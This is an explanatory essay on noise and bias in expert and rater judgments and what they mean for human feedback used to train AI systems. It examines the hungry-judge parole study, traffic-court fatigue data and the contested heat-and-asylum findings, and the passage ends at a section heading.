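# Irrelevant influences on expert judgment, and what they mean for human feedback on AI systems

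## Noise, bias and the human judgments that steer AI systems

People who judge the same thing twice often reach different verdicts, partly because of irrelevant circumstances such as the time of day or the case they judged just before. Researchers have looked for such effects among judges, doctors and teachers. The effects matter for artificial intelligence too, because developers use human ratings to train and check AI systems. Suppose a rater gives the same chatbot response 80 out of 100 in the morning and 60 in the evening. A system that learns only from the morning score will treat this way of answering as better than a system that learns only from the evening score. A system that learns from both will settle near 70, which may be harmless. But if the rater happens to score mostly medical answers in the evening, the system will learn that its medical answers are worse than they are.

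Swings this large occur in real data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a rater who scored the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and gave it 10, 50 and 100. This extreme case comes from a group of 44 repeated ratings that all differed by at least 15 points, and the scores alone don't indicate the cause.

An *extraneous influence* is anything that changes a judgment but has no bearing on the merits of the case. What counts as extraneous depends on the task. A grader who has to rank the class should consider the quality of the previous essay, but one who marks against a fixed standard should not.

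Such influences can produce two kinds of error, bias and noise. *Bias* is the average error of a set of judgments, in one direction, and *noise* is unwanted variation among judgments of the same case. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, drawn from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, illustrates both with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots all land off target in the same area, so a spectator could guess where the next will go, while a noisy team's shots scatter around the bull's-eye. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that "bias" also names a psychological mechanism inside one person's head, but calculating error requires only the statistical sense.

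### Splitting up the error

A simple identity connects the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments. Each error is the bias plus a remainder, and the remainders average to zero. The cross-terms therefore vanish when we square the errors and average them, leaving only the two squares. Reducing either square by a given amount improves accuracy equally.

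Suppose an essay deserves 70, and two graders each mark it on two days.

| | First day | Second day | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 74 | 76 | 75 |
| Grader B | 66 | 68 | 67 |
| Both | 70 | 72 | 71 |

The errors are +4, +6, −4 and −2. Their squares are 16, 36, 16 and 4, which gives a mean squared error of 18. The errors average +1, so bias² is 1 and noise² is the remaining 17. The difference between the graders accounts for 16 of that, because their averages each lie 4 points from the common mean of 71. The other 1 comes from each grader's scores falling a point above or below his or her own average. This is *occasion noise*, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times.

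The 16 is harder to label. Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish *level noise*, which arises because some people are consistently harsher than others, from *pattern noise*, which arises because people differ over particular cases. In *Precision in the Face of Noise*, Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) give the rule as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where system noise is the total, and illustrate it with radiotherapy. An oncologist who consistently outlines a larger treatment area than a colleague adds level noise. Oncologists who respond differently to a particular type of tumour add pattern noise. In this scheme, occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing conditions such as fatigue or time pressure.

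One essay cannot separate level noise from pattern noise. Grader A may be 8 points more generous than grader B with everything, or may just like this essay more. A second essay would help to settle it. If A averages 65 on that one and B averages 57, the gap is again 8 points and the whole variance of 16 is level noise. If A averages 57 and B averages 65, both graders average 66 over the two essays, and the variance is all pattern noise. If each grader had marked each essay only once, we could not have separated occasion noise from the other components.

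Because of this split, averaging each grader's two marks lowers the mean squared error only from 18 to 17, while averaging the two graders' marks from the same day lowers it to 2. Experiments with real people show a similar pattern, at least for guesses about facts. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler estimated that asking yourself a question twice gives about a tenth of the benefit of asking someone else, according to a passage of the book quoted in *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023).

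Half of the remaining 2 is the overall bias. The other half arises because both graders marked 2 points higher on the second day. If they worked on the same two days, something about the second day may have raised both graders' marks, and adding more graders affected in the same way would not remove the effect.

For a single essay that could have landed on either day, the lift is luck and counts as noise. But if the school always sends one class's essays on the first day and another's on the second, the second class gets 2 points too many on average, which is a bias in its favor. The same thing happens wherever the same people always come last in the queue. Wahid and colleagues note a parallel in psychology, where a mental habit that most judges share shifts the average, while one that varies from judge to judge shows up as noise.

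Calculating the bias requires knowing that the essay deserves 70. The noise of 17 can be calculated without that number, because it depends only on how far the marks differ from one another. An organisation can therefore measure noise before it knows who is right, by giving several employees the same case. Nesterak cites the book's example of an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, when the figure was closer to 55. Hai-Jew reports that the book does not use the error equation for evaluative judgments, because the idea of error is much harder to apply without a true value. Many ratings of AI responses are judgments of this kind, since no answer key gives the correct score for a joke or a letter of condolence.

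Some variation is desirable. Kahneman gave the example of film reviewers, whom nobody wants to be identical. Two raters who prefer different AI responses may want different things, and the developer has to decide whether the system should respond to everyone in the same way. A change in one rater's preference between morning and evening is harder to defend as diversity, though Ghafouri and colleagues allow that a person may weigh different legitimate considerations on different occasions.

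### Where human judgments enter AI development

An *oversight signal* is a human judgment of an AI system's output used to train, correct, approve or audit the system. A common form is the *preference label*, a record of which of two responses a rater preferred. The rater usually sees the responses side by side and marks a scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers often then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner.

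Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method in Lambert's title, has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels from human raters and use them to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score. In the third step, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Raters take no part in this last step, so their preferences, whatever the reasons behind them, reach the language model only through the scores.

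Labels and scores meet in a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. Because the formula has no term for the time of day, a rater who picks A in the morning and B in the evening pulls the two scores together, just as if the responses were close in quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way answers to mathematical problems are, because raters work under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity.

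In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that the effects of a rater's condition average out over many labels when they are independent and centred on a stable preference. A persistent shift in one direction remains, as the second day's lift did in the essay example. Their paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements of tired or distressed raters. They also explain that outsiders would struggle to check, because the datasets open to analysis usually lack any record of breaks, workload or time on task. These datasets contain the prompts, the responses and the choice, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. How much noise a reward model can tolerate is a separate, mathematical question.

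The timing of ratings can also coincide with real changes in the model. According to Lambert, labels work best when raters compare responses from the current family of models, and suppliers deliver the labels in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks. If successive batches cover successive versions of a model, a gradual change in the raters would look like a change in the model. Nobody seems to know how large this drift might be, and Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on raters' own preferences among the field's open questions.

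Developers now get many preference labels from AI models instead of people, and they train models on mathematics and code by checking the answers automatically. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, but that leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

Developers also rely on human judgment to measure what a model can do. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. The expert raters for *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional work, gave pass-or-fail verdicts on narrow criteria and agreed 99.8 percent of the time. The two projects differ in too many ways for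 the gap to measure anything precisely, but a rater's mood is less likely to affect the answer to a narrow factual question than a choice between two whole reports.

High agreement between raters does not guarantee accuracy. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that raters can agree because they all misread the task in the same way. An agreement check would also miss an influence that shifted every rater's judgment in the same direction. The direct test for occasion noise is to ask the same person the same question again, but few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology research, reported such a test.

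Finally, people supervise AI systems in use. A reviewer may approve an action before an AI agent takes it, or audit a sample of finished work afterwards. Often only one person judges each case, and only once. There are then no other judgments to average out the noise, so a reviewer's momentary lapse affects the decision in full.

### Why the order of cases matters

It is hard to have the same person judge the same case twice. People who recognise a case tend to repeat their earlier answer, partly to save effort and partly to stay consistent, according to a passage that Hai-Jew quotes from the book. Courts also won't hear the same prisoner both before and after lunch for a study. Most field studies of fatigue or sequence therefore compare different cases that the same people decided at different times.

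That substitution can make a difference between essays look like a change in the grader. Suppose a grader never tires and judges every essay correctly. Of the 100 essays in the morning pile, 60 deserve to pass, and of the 100 in the afternoon pile, 40 do. A researcher who sees only the times and the verdicts will find that the pass rate fell from 60 to 40 percent, though the grader did nothing to cause the drop.

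The comparison works if the order of cases is *as-if random*, meaning that nobody randomised it but it is unrelated to the merits. The term can make a comparison sound more reliable than it is. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, compares two studies that were both originally presented as natural experiments. In Texas, state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide who would serve two years and who would serve four. In Copenhagen, officials chose four of fifteen districts for a trial of local administration, aiming to make the four representative of the city. Researchers know the odds only for the Texas draw. Titiunik considers this a difference of kind, because researchers who rely on as-if random assignment do not know the probabilities and have to argue that they are unrelated to the outcome. Showing that the order was unpredictable is not enough, because if a clerk moves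 short files forward on crowded mornings, the order is unpredictable but still depends on what is in the files.

Researchers can partly test the assumption that the order of cases is as-if random. If it is, features recorded before the decision, such as the seriousness of a charge, should be similar early and late in the day. Researchers cannot check features that nobody recorded, and more data will not help with those, since a million decisions from a sorted queue give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Critics of the best-known study in this field, on Israeli parole boards and their meal breaks, have disputed how its cases came to be ordered.

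## Israeli parole boards and the meal-break pattern

The best-known evidence that tired or hungry people judge differently comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges led two parole boards that handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions.

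Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after the break. All eight judges were more likely to rule favourably on the first three cases of a session than on the last three.

The fall to zero depends on a small number of cases, because few sessions ran long enough to reach the latest positions in the order. The researchers left the last 5 percent of each session's data out of their graph for this reason. They report in a supplement that the drop is about 45 percentage points, not 65, when only 80 percent of each session's cases are included. They also counted a postponement as an unfavourable ruling, because it keeps the prisoner where he is. Postponements made up 48 percent of the unfavourable rulings, or nearly a third of all rulings, and the board usually looked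 at those cases again about a month later.

Danziger and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of case order, controlling for the judge, the seriousness of the crime, the months served, earlier prison terms, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. Each further case that day lowered the odds of a favourable ruling by about 7 percent. On top of that trend, the first case after the snack had nearly three times the odds of cases from the fourth onward in the same session, and the first case after lunch had about 18 times the odds.

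They also argued that the order of cases was effectively random. Cases usually came up in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. The judge chose when to take a break but did not know the details of the next case. The recorded features of the cases were similar early and late in a session. Prisoners in the first three cases had served an average of 1.91 earlier terms, compared with 1.95 for those in the last three. Crimes were slightly more serious in the first three, which should have made early rulings harsher.

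The researchers proposed *mental depletion* as the explanation: making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, and a depleted judge would take the easy option of leaving the prisoner in prison. Unfavourable rulings took 5.21 minutes on average, compared with 7.37 for favourable ones, and their written verdicts were about half as long. But the researchers called this explanation speculation. They had not measured the judges' mood or mental resources, and they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest, because every break included a meal. Levav was less cautious in Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, where he described the work as showing the consequences of mental fatigue.

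### Who went last

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed in a letter later that year that the order of cases was effectively random. They reanalysed the original data, collected more, and interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge. Chatziathanasiou (2022) summarises their findings in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. About a third of prisoners had no lawyer, and they succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with one. Approval rates would therefore fall toward the end of a session even if judges never tired.

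These rates also limit how much the objection can explain. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, the success rate would fall from 35 to 15 percent. The graph shows a drop of more than 60 points, not 20. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard suspected that lawyers with several clients also presented their strongest cases first, which would add to the drop by an unknown amount.

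Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, and that lawyers with several clients were too rare to matter. They also denied that the prison of origin determined the order of cases. Chatziathanasiou finds the reply inconclusive because Danziger and colleagues had data on the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days and did not report whether controlling for lawyers made the decline smaller. Controlling for whether a lawyer was present also does not account for the strength of the lawyer's case. The arrival of lawyers cannot explain the order in which the boards heard prisoners who had none.

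### Too large to be fatigue

The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued in a 2017 blog post that the effect is impossibly large. He relied on a calculation by Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, who expressed the drop as a standardised difference, or *d*. This is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For two percentages, researchers can estimate it from the odds:

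d ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

A fall from 65 to 5 percent lowers the odds of a favourable ruling from 1.86 to 0.053. The odds ratio is about 35, which converts to a Cohen's d of 1.96. Lakens points out that this is about as large as the height difference between Dutch men and women aged 21. If hunger affected people so strongly, he writes, society would "fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45", and the effect would be obvious without a study. He found few effects of this size in a large review of social psychology, and those were close to tautologies, such as the finding that personality traits are stable over time.

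A commenter on *The Bias You Didn't Expect*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, argued that some prisoners presumably have very strong cases and others very weak ones, and that even a tired judge should be able to tell them apart. The approval rate would be unlikely to swing between 65 percent and almost zero if many cases were that clear.

Lakens concludes that readers should dismiss the finding. His argument is strong against fatigue as the only cause, but the rulings still need an explanation. Sorting can easily produce a large gap, and if a clerk put all the strong cases first, d could be far above 2. The size of the drop is therefore a reason to look harder at how the cases were ordered. The size also depends on which cases are compared. For the 45-point drop in the supplement, from 65 to about 20 percent, the same formula gives a d of about 1.1.

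Laboratory research on depletion gives even less reason to expect a large effect. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control, another does an easy version, and then both do a second, demanding task. If depletion occurs, the first group should do worse on it. Glöckner cites a 2013 analysis that put the average effect between −0.10 and 0.25 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. He also cites a preregistered test in 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, that found a d of 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2021 a team led by the psychologist Kathleen Vohs, an early proponent of depletion, published another preregistered test with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants. Its main analysis gave a d of 0.06, also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

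These experiments don't rule out fatigue among judges. Glöckner allows that a morning of parole hearings may be more tiring than a short computer task, though a preregistered study of Swedish nurses found no decision fatigue in real work either. But the 2011 explanation was credible because of laboratory findings, and the large preregistered laboratory tests have not found the effect.

### A judge who never tires

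Glöckner also showed how the pattern could arise without any change in the judge. His explanation starts from the fact that favourable rulings took about two minutes longer than unfavourable ones. A judge who wants lunch at a reasonable hour will avoid starting a long case just before it, and the long cases are more often the favourable ones. He simulated such a judge as follows:

1. Create 10,000 cases in random order and give each a 36 percent chance of deserving a favourable ruling, which matches the real share.
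2. Give each case a length. Favourable cases average 7.37 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.21, with random variation around both averages.
3. Let the judge work through the cases in sessions of up to 60 minutes. If the next case would run past the limit, the judge takes a break and begins the next session with that case.
4. Calculate the share of favourable rulings at each position in a session.

The judge in this simulation decides every case correctly, yet the rate of favourable rulings falls from about 45 percent to almost zero.

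Suppose 5 minutes remain before the break, which is long enough for 12 percent of favourable cases and 46 percent of unfavourable ones. Of every 100 cases that could come next, about 4 of the 36 favourable ones and 29 of the 64 unfavourable ones would fit. So only 4 of the 33 cases that the judge would hear in this slot, or about 12 percent, end in the prisoner's favour. The other 67 cases would have to wait until after the break, and 32 of them, or 48 percent, are favourable. The rate of favourable rulings therefore jumps at the start of the next session, even though the meal has no effect on the judge in this example.

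This is an example of *selective dropout*, which occurs when some kinds of case are missing from part of the data. It can create a trend even when judges' behavior doesn't change. It affects more than the final position on the graph because sessions end after different numbers of cases, so the eighth case is last in some sessions and in the middle of others.

The strength of the effect depends on how much case lengths vary. Glöckner used a standard deviation of 2 minutes, although the real figure was about 5, because a larger one would have given many cases a negative length. He also ran a version with a skewed distribution, which allows more variation, and reports a similar pattern. But his numbers for that version make the filter weaker. With 5 minutes left, about 38 percent of favourable cases and 55 percent of unfavourable ones would fit, so 28 percent of the cases heard would be favourable.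 Even with almost no time left, the share would stay at about 25 percent. Planning around lunch produces a slope in both versions, but a fall to near zero seems to require case lengths that vary less than the real ones.

The judge also needs some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that a clerk gave the judge the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner answers that a rough guess would do, and that the judge might be able to base it on the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer. The judge would not need to know how the case would end.

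Glöckner then removed the judge's foresight, so that the judge keeps hearing cases until one runs past the limit, finishes it and takes a break. The slope disappeared, because whether the judge heard a ninth case now depended only on the length of the first eight. The slope returned, with a drop of roughly 15 percentage points, when he cut the last 5 percent of cases from each session, as he understood the 2011 study to have done, and added a slight correlation between successive rulings. He attributes the drop to the cut. Favourable rulings tend to take longer, so they are more likely to run past the limit and end a session, and the cut removes some of these last cases.

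The 2011 data may not have had this problem. Danziger and colleagues wrote that their graph used "the first 95% of the data from each session". If they trimmed the end of each day's session separately, Glöckner's point applies. But they may have pooled sessions, such as all the morning ones, and dropped the latest positions because few sessions reached them. That would remove all rulings at those positions, favourable or not, and would not create a slope. They also describe the cut only for their graphs, so the decline in their regressions may not depend on it.

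Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points. He concedes that it cannot easily explain the high rate at the very start of the day, since judges would rarely hold a long case over to the next morning. He could not test his account on the original rulings, because the people who had given the researchers access to the data would not let them share it.

### New rulings from the same setting

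Two of the original researchers have since studied the Israeli parole hearings again, with two new colleagues. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests, made on 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. This time they included the last cases of each session. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent as a session went on. By the formula above, this drop gives a d of about 0.7, roughly a third of the figure Lakens called impossible.

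The new data confirm that prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer. The share with a lawyer was 17 percentage points higher in the first three cases of a session than in the rest. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole, after controlling for the other recorded features. Multiplying the two figures suggests that lawyers account for only about 3 points of the difference in parole rates between early and late cases. Meier and colleagues also analyzed prisoners with and without lawyers separately and report that lawyers do not explain the decline.

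They also tested Glöckner's account. If judges put off long cases until after a break, cases should be longer at the start of a session than at the end. But hearing length barely changed with position, by an estimated 0.04 minutes per case (standard error 0.16). The decline shrank but did not disappear when they removed the last three cases of each session. Time management therefore looks like a minor part of the explanation in these data.

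The order of cases is still a problem. Officials told the researchers that the prison service had set it at random, whereas the 2011 study had said it depended on when lawyers arrived. But prisoners with lawyers were not spread evenly over the session, as they would have been in a random order. Meier and colleagues mention that late vans and late lawyers sometimes changed the order. Eleven other features they checked were balanced, but they had no record of some things that judges must consider by law, such as pending charges.

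Their main result adds to this doubt. They used the order of cases as a natural experiment to test whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison. Each later place in the order lowered the chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points and raised the chance of a later return to prison by about 0.9. If the order affected returns to prison only through the parole decision, denying parole to a borderline prisoner would raise his chance of returning by 64 points. The average rate of return was 42 percent, and a simple comparison of prisoners with and without parole gives a difference of only 12 points after controls.

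Meier and colleagues suggest that borderline prisoners may benefit from release more than others. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 26 points. Another possible reading is that the prisoners who appeared late were already more likely to reoffend, in ways the files did not record. They would then have received parole less often and returned to prison more often even without any effect of fatigue. The researchers calculate that such unrecorded differences would have to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to explain the results, but this assumes that the recorded features are a good guide to the unrecorded ones. Outsiders cannot check this, because a confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from sharing these data too.

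Even if the order of cases did affect rulings, depletion would not have to be the cause. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, point out that the 2011 study never tested that explanation. According to Meier and colleagues, Daljord and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in the original data but found that judges who had just granted parole were more likely to grant it again. Depletion would predict the opposite if granting parole is the more tiring option. The result also differs from the negative autocorrelation reported among some other judges. It could mean that similar cases tended to come one after another, which would be one more sign that the order was not random.

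Other workplaces offer better control over the order of cases. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* examined credit officers at a bank, where an electronic system assigned and ordered the decisions so that officers could not choose what came next. The study also checked whether customers' repayment rates varied with the time of the decision, which would have revealed a difference in the applications. Parole researchers have no check as clear, because the ruling changes what the prisoner can do next.

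### Traffic courts in Arkansas

Few lower courts in the United States record when each hearing starts, so researchers have had little chance to look for the same pattern there. Arkansas traffic courts do, and Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, collected all the traffic cases that closed in the state's most populous county in 2019 and 2020. Most drivers had paid their tickets without a hearing, leaving about 16,500 charges that came before a judge. About 1,800 of these went to trial, and the rest ended at arraignment, the short first hearing where a driver enters a plea.

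The researchers expected tired judges to let charges stand, since judges usually accept the police officer's evidence at an arraignment. Their model controlled for the type of offence, the judge, the driver's plea, the number of charges and whether the driver had a lawyer. The predicted rate of dismissal at arraignment fell from about 30 percent at the start of a session to under 18 percent at the end, or about 3 percentage points an hour, an effect size (d) of about 0.4. In their conclusion, they write that judges with more time on the bench had a "higher" likelihood of dismissing charges. This appears to be a slip, because the abstract, the results and the graph all show a decline.

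Hemrajani and Hobert found no such pattern at trials or in fines. They had predicted the difference between arraignments and trials. The arraignments they watched took about a minute each, while a trial could take an hour or two and gave the judge time to weigh the evidence. But with so few trials, they could easily have missed a modest effect. The fines are harder to reconcile with fatigue. The researchers had predicted that tired judges would impose higher fines, because the maximum is what drivers pay if they don't go to court, but the amounts did not change with the time of the hearing.

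Time management is a less likely explanation here than in Israel, since a judge has little reason to put off a case that takes a minute. The order of cases is a bigger concern. Clerks called cases in the order they had processed them, and the clerk and lawyers the researchers interviewed said this had nothing to do with the charges. School-age drivers could jump the queue, but they made up less than 8 percent of observed cases. This is a reasonable argument for as-if random order, though it rests mostly on what the staff said. The Israeli board members had also been confident about their hearings. When Danziger and colleagues asked 16 of them how rulings varied with the order of cases, 15 said there was no relation.

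### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

Chatziathanasiou, a legal scholar, examined how writers on law and technology use the parole study. Critics of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend worry that it may be biased against some groups, that companies keep its workings secret, and that judges may trust it too much. Its defenders often reply that human judges are biased too. They cite the parole study as proof that a prisoner's freedom can depend on when the judge last ate, which would make almost any software look like an improvement.

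He objects that this reply uses weak evidence to describe the problem, and that a wrong description leads to the wrong remedy. If Israeli lawmakers had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, he argues, they would have taken on new risks without fixing an existing problem. He also worries about trust in the courts, and reports that far-right politicians in Germany have cited the hungry judges to demand less money for judges and harsher sentences.

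Chatziathanasiou goes too far in concluding that there is no hungry judge effect. Glöckner showed only that much of the pattern could have another cause, and the newly collected Israeli rulings still show a decline, though a smaller one. But Chatziathanasiou's objection to the argument for AI does not depend on that conclusion. Even if judges do become harsher as a session goes on, a court could take more frequent breaks, as Meier and colleagues suggest, or shuffle the order of cases so that no group of prisoners always comes last. Finding out whether software would decide more fairly requires comparing its errors with those of judges on the same cases.

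## Heat, lost sleep and judges' rulings

Much of the argument over the Israeli parole boards concerns who decided the order of the cases. A study of the weather avoids that problem because courts usually set hearing dates long before anyone knows how hot the day will be. If judges rule differently on days that are unusually warm for the season, the merits of the cases are unlikely to be the reason.

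Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, studied about 207,000 asylum cases that US immigration courts closed between January 2000 and September 2004. They estimated that each extra 10°F (5.6°C) of outdoor temperature lowered the chance of being granted asylum by 1.075 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.274. This was 6.55 percent of the average grant rate, which implies a rate of about 16 percent. The result was surprising because the judges worked indoors with climate control.

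### Comparing warm and cool days

Hot days are more common in Miami than in Seattle, and in July than in January, and the applicants may also differ by city and season. Heyes and Saberian accounted for this with *fixed effects*, which remove each group's average from the comparison. They included fixed effects for each judge, nationality, type of case, day of the week and year, and for each combination of city and calendar month. They therefore compared a warm January day in Chicago mainly with other January days in Chicago. They also controlled for five other weather variables, such as rain and cloud, and for three air pollutants.

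They then ran placebo tests, which repeat an analysis with a cause that should have no effect. Roodman (2025) describes the results in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, an independent review written as a judge's opinion. The effect almost disappeared when they used the weather from one day or 100 days before or after the case. It also weakened when they used the farthest weather station instead of the nearest. When they entered the temperatures of seven consecutive days together, only the temperature on the day of the case mattered much. The main result also held with eight different sets of fixed effects and when they removed winter cases, Californian cases, and the most and least lenient judges.

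But as Roodman points out, placebo tests can't distinguish a real effect from a chance pattern that someone has selected. Suppose judges in these years refused more applicants on warm days purely by chance. Shifting the weather by a day would break up that coincidence just as it would break up a real effect.

### What the corrections did

In *Comment on “Temperature and Decisions”*, the legal scholar Holger Spamann (2022) reports several errors in the data and code. Seven courts had weather or pollution readings from the wrong city. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, had readings from Arlington, Texas. The weather was supposed to be averaged from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m., but the hours were in Greenwich time. In Los Angeles in winter, that window runs from 10 p.m. the evening before to 8 a.m., so most of it falls before anyone has arrived at court.

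Heyes and Saberian had also counted cases that applicants withdrew or abandoned as denials, although no judge had decided them. Withdrawn cases made up 20 percent of the data and abandoned cases another 7 percent. All 47,555 cases from 2001 had dropped out because carbon monoxide readings were missing. The table gives Spamann's estimates as he corrected these problems one after another and then added more years of data.

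| Version of the analysis | Cases | Change in grants per 10°F (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 206,924 | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Correct cities and local time | 202,963 | −0.67 | 0.27 |
| 2001 restored, distant pollution readings removed | 248,587 | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Same analysis with newly downloaded data | 267,222 | −0.48 | 0.29 |
| Only grants and denials by a judge | 138,938 | −0.39 | 0.36 |
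| Grants and denials, 1990–2019 | 695,084 | +0.27 | 0.14 |
| Same, with hearing dates and fiscal years | 606,754 | +0.30 | 0.13 |

The corrections removed almost two-thirds of the original effect. The result in the fifth row is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that heat affects judges. Nearly half of the closed cases had ended without a judge's decision on asylum, and including them should have diluted any effect on judges. Removing them should therefore have roughly doubled the estimate, from −0.48 to about −0.9. The estimate shrank instead, although the standard error is too large to rule out −0.9.

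The corrected data for 2000–2004 are compatible with both the original result and no effect, since the 95 percent confidence interval in the fifth row runs from −1.12 to 0.34. The longer period is much more informative. Its estimates have the opposite sign, and every interval Spamann calculated for it excludes the original drop of 1.075 points by a wide margin.

The last row also uses different dates. Heyes and Saberian treated the date in their data as the hearing date, but it was the date the judge completed the case. The two dates are the same in only half of the cases that judges decided. In another 40 percent, the judge completed the case after the hearing, sometimes because he or she took time to write a decision.

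Judges can choose when to complete a case, which weakens the claim that the weather on the completion date is as-if random. Roodman relays an example from Spamann: judges who dislike refusing people to their faces might postpone those decisions and write them up later. If they do this paperwork on days when it is too hot to go out, denials will cluster on hot days even though heat has not changed anyone's mind. Neither claims that this happened often. Hearing dates are set far ahead, so Spamann used them for his final estimate. He left out the 10 percent of cases with a hearing after completion, because the records no longer gave the date of the relevant hearing.

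### Leaving out Chinese applicants

In a 2022 correction and reply, Heyes and Saberian fixed the locations and hours and removed the cases that judges had not decided, but did not address the confusion over dates. They accepted Spamann's evidence that the effect did not extend to other decades. Saberian (2022) still described the main results as "qualitatively unchanged" in *Data and Code for: Correction to “Temperature and Decisions”*.

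That conclusion depends on the reply's new choice to leave out all Chinese applicants, who made up 26,928 of the 109,800 remaining cases. Without them, each extra 10°F lowered the chance of asylum by 0.974 percentage points (standard error 0.482). Including them shrinks the drop to about 0.37 points (standard error 0.38).

The reason for the exclusion was a special route to asylum that Congress created in 1996 for people fleeing coercive population control. In practice it served people affected by China's one-child policy, and Congress capped it at 1,000 grants a year. The reply argued that judges used different criteria for these applicants, whose circumstances were easier to establish. Roodman takes this to mean that judges had less discretion, which would give the temperature less influence on their rulings.

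He found no sign of reduced discretion. In New York, judges differed about as widely over Chinese applicants as over everyone else. An earlier study he cites found one judge who never granted asylum to a Chinese applicant and another who granted it in 90 percent of such cases.

A lack of discretion doesn't fit the temperature estimates either. If judges had little choice over Chinese applicants, heat should have had almost no effect on their cases. But when Roodman applied the reply's method to these applicants alone, he found that warmer weather strongly favoured them. A rough calculation agrees, since if dropping a quarter of the cases moves the average effect from −0.37 to −0.97, the effect in the dropped quarter must be about +1.5. Anyone who accepts that heat made judges harsher toward other applicants therefore has to explain why it seems to have made the same judges kinder to Chinese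 ones.

Roodman calculates that excluding Chinese applicants would also have barely changed the original 2019 estimate, from −1.075 to −1.072. The exclusion mattered only after the errors were corrected. It does not restore the result under Spamann's method, which gives an estimate of +0.10 for the non-Chinese cases of 2000–2004, with a standard error of 0.48. For 1990–2019, Spamann reports +0.29 without Chinese applicants from the years of the cap. Roodman could not reproduce that figure exactly, but he got +0.32 when he ran the code.

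Heyes and Saberian had also studied California parole hearings from 2012 to 2015. They found that each extra 10°F lowered the chance of parole by 1.56 percentage points, or by 3.57 points after they dropped hearings without a clear decision and made other corrections. Roodman obtained the records for 2016 to 2019, repeated the corrected analysis, and estimated a change of −0.42 points, with a standard error of 0.78. This estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a drop of 1.56 points, but not with one of 3.57.

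Roodman concludes that the asylum result is a product of "filtration", his term for any process that selects striking results over dull ones. Researchers, referees and editors can all contribute without meaning to. He infers this from the pattern of results and has no record of how the analysis developed. His case is still strong, because nobody has offered a reason why heat should affect rulings on non-Chinese applicants in 2000–2004 but not rulings in the larger samples.

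### Heat in other courts

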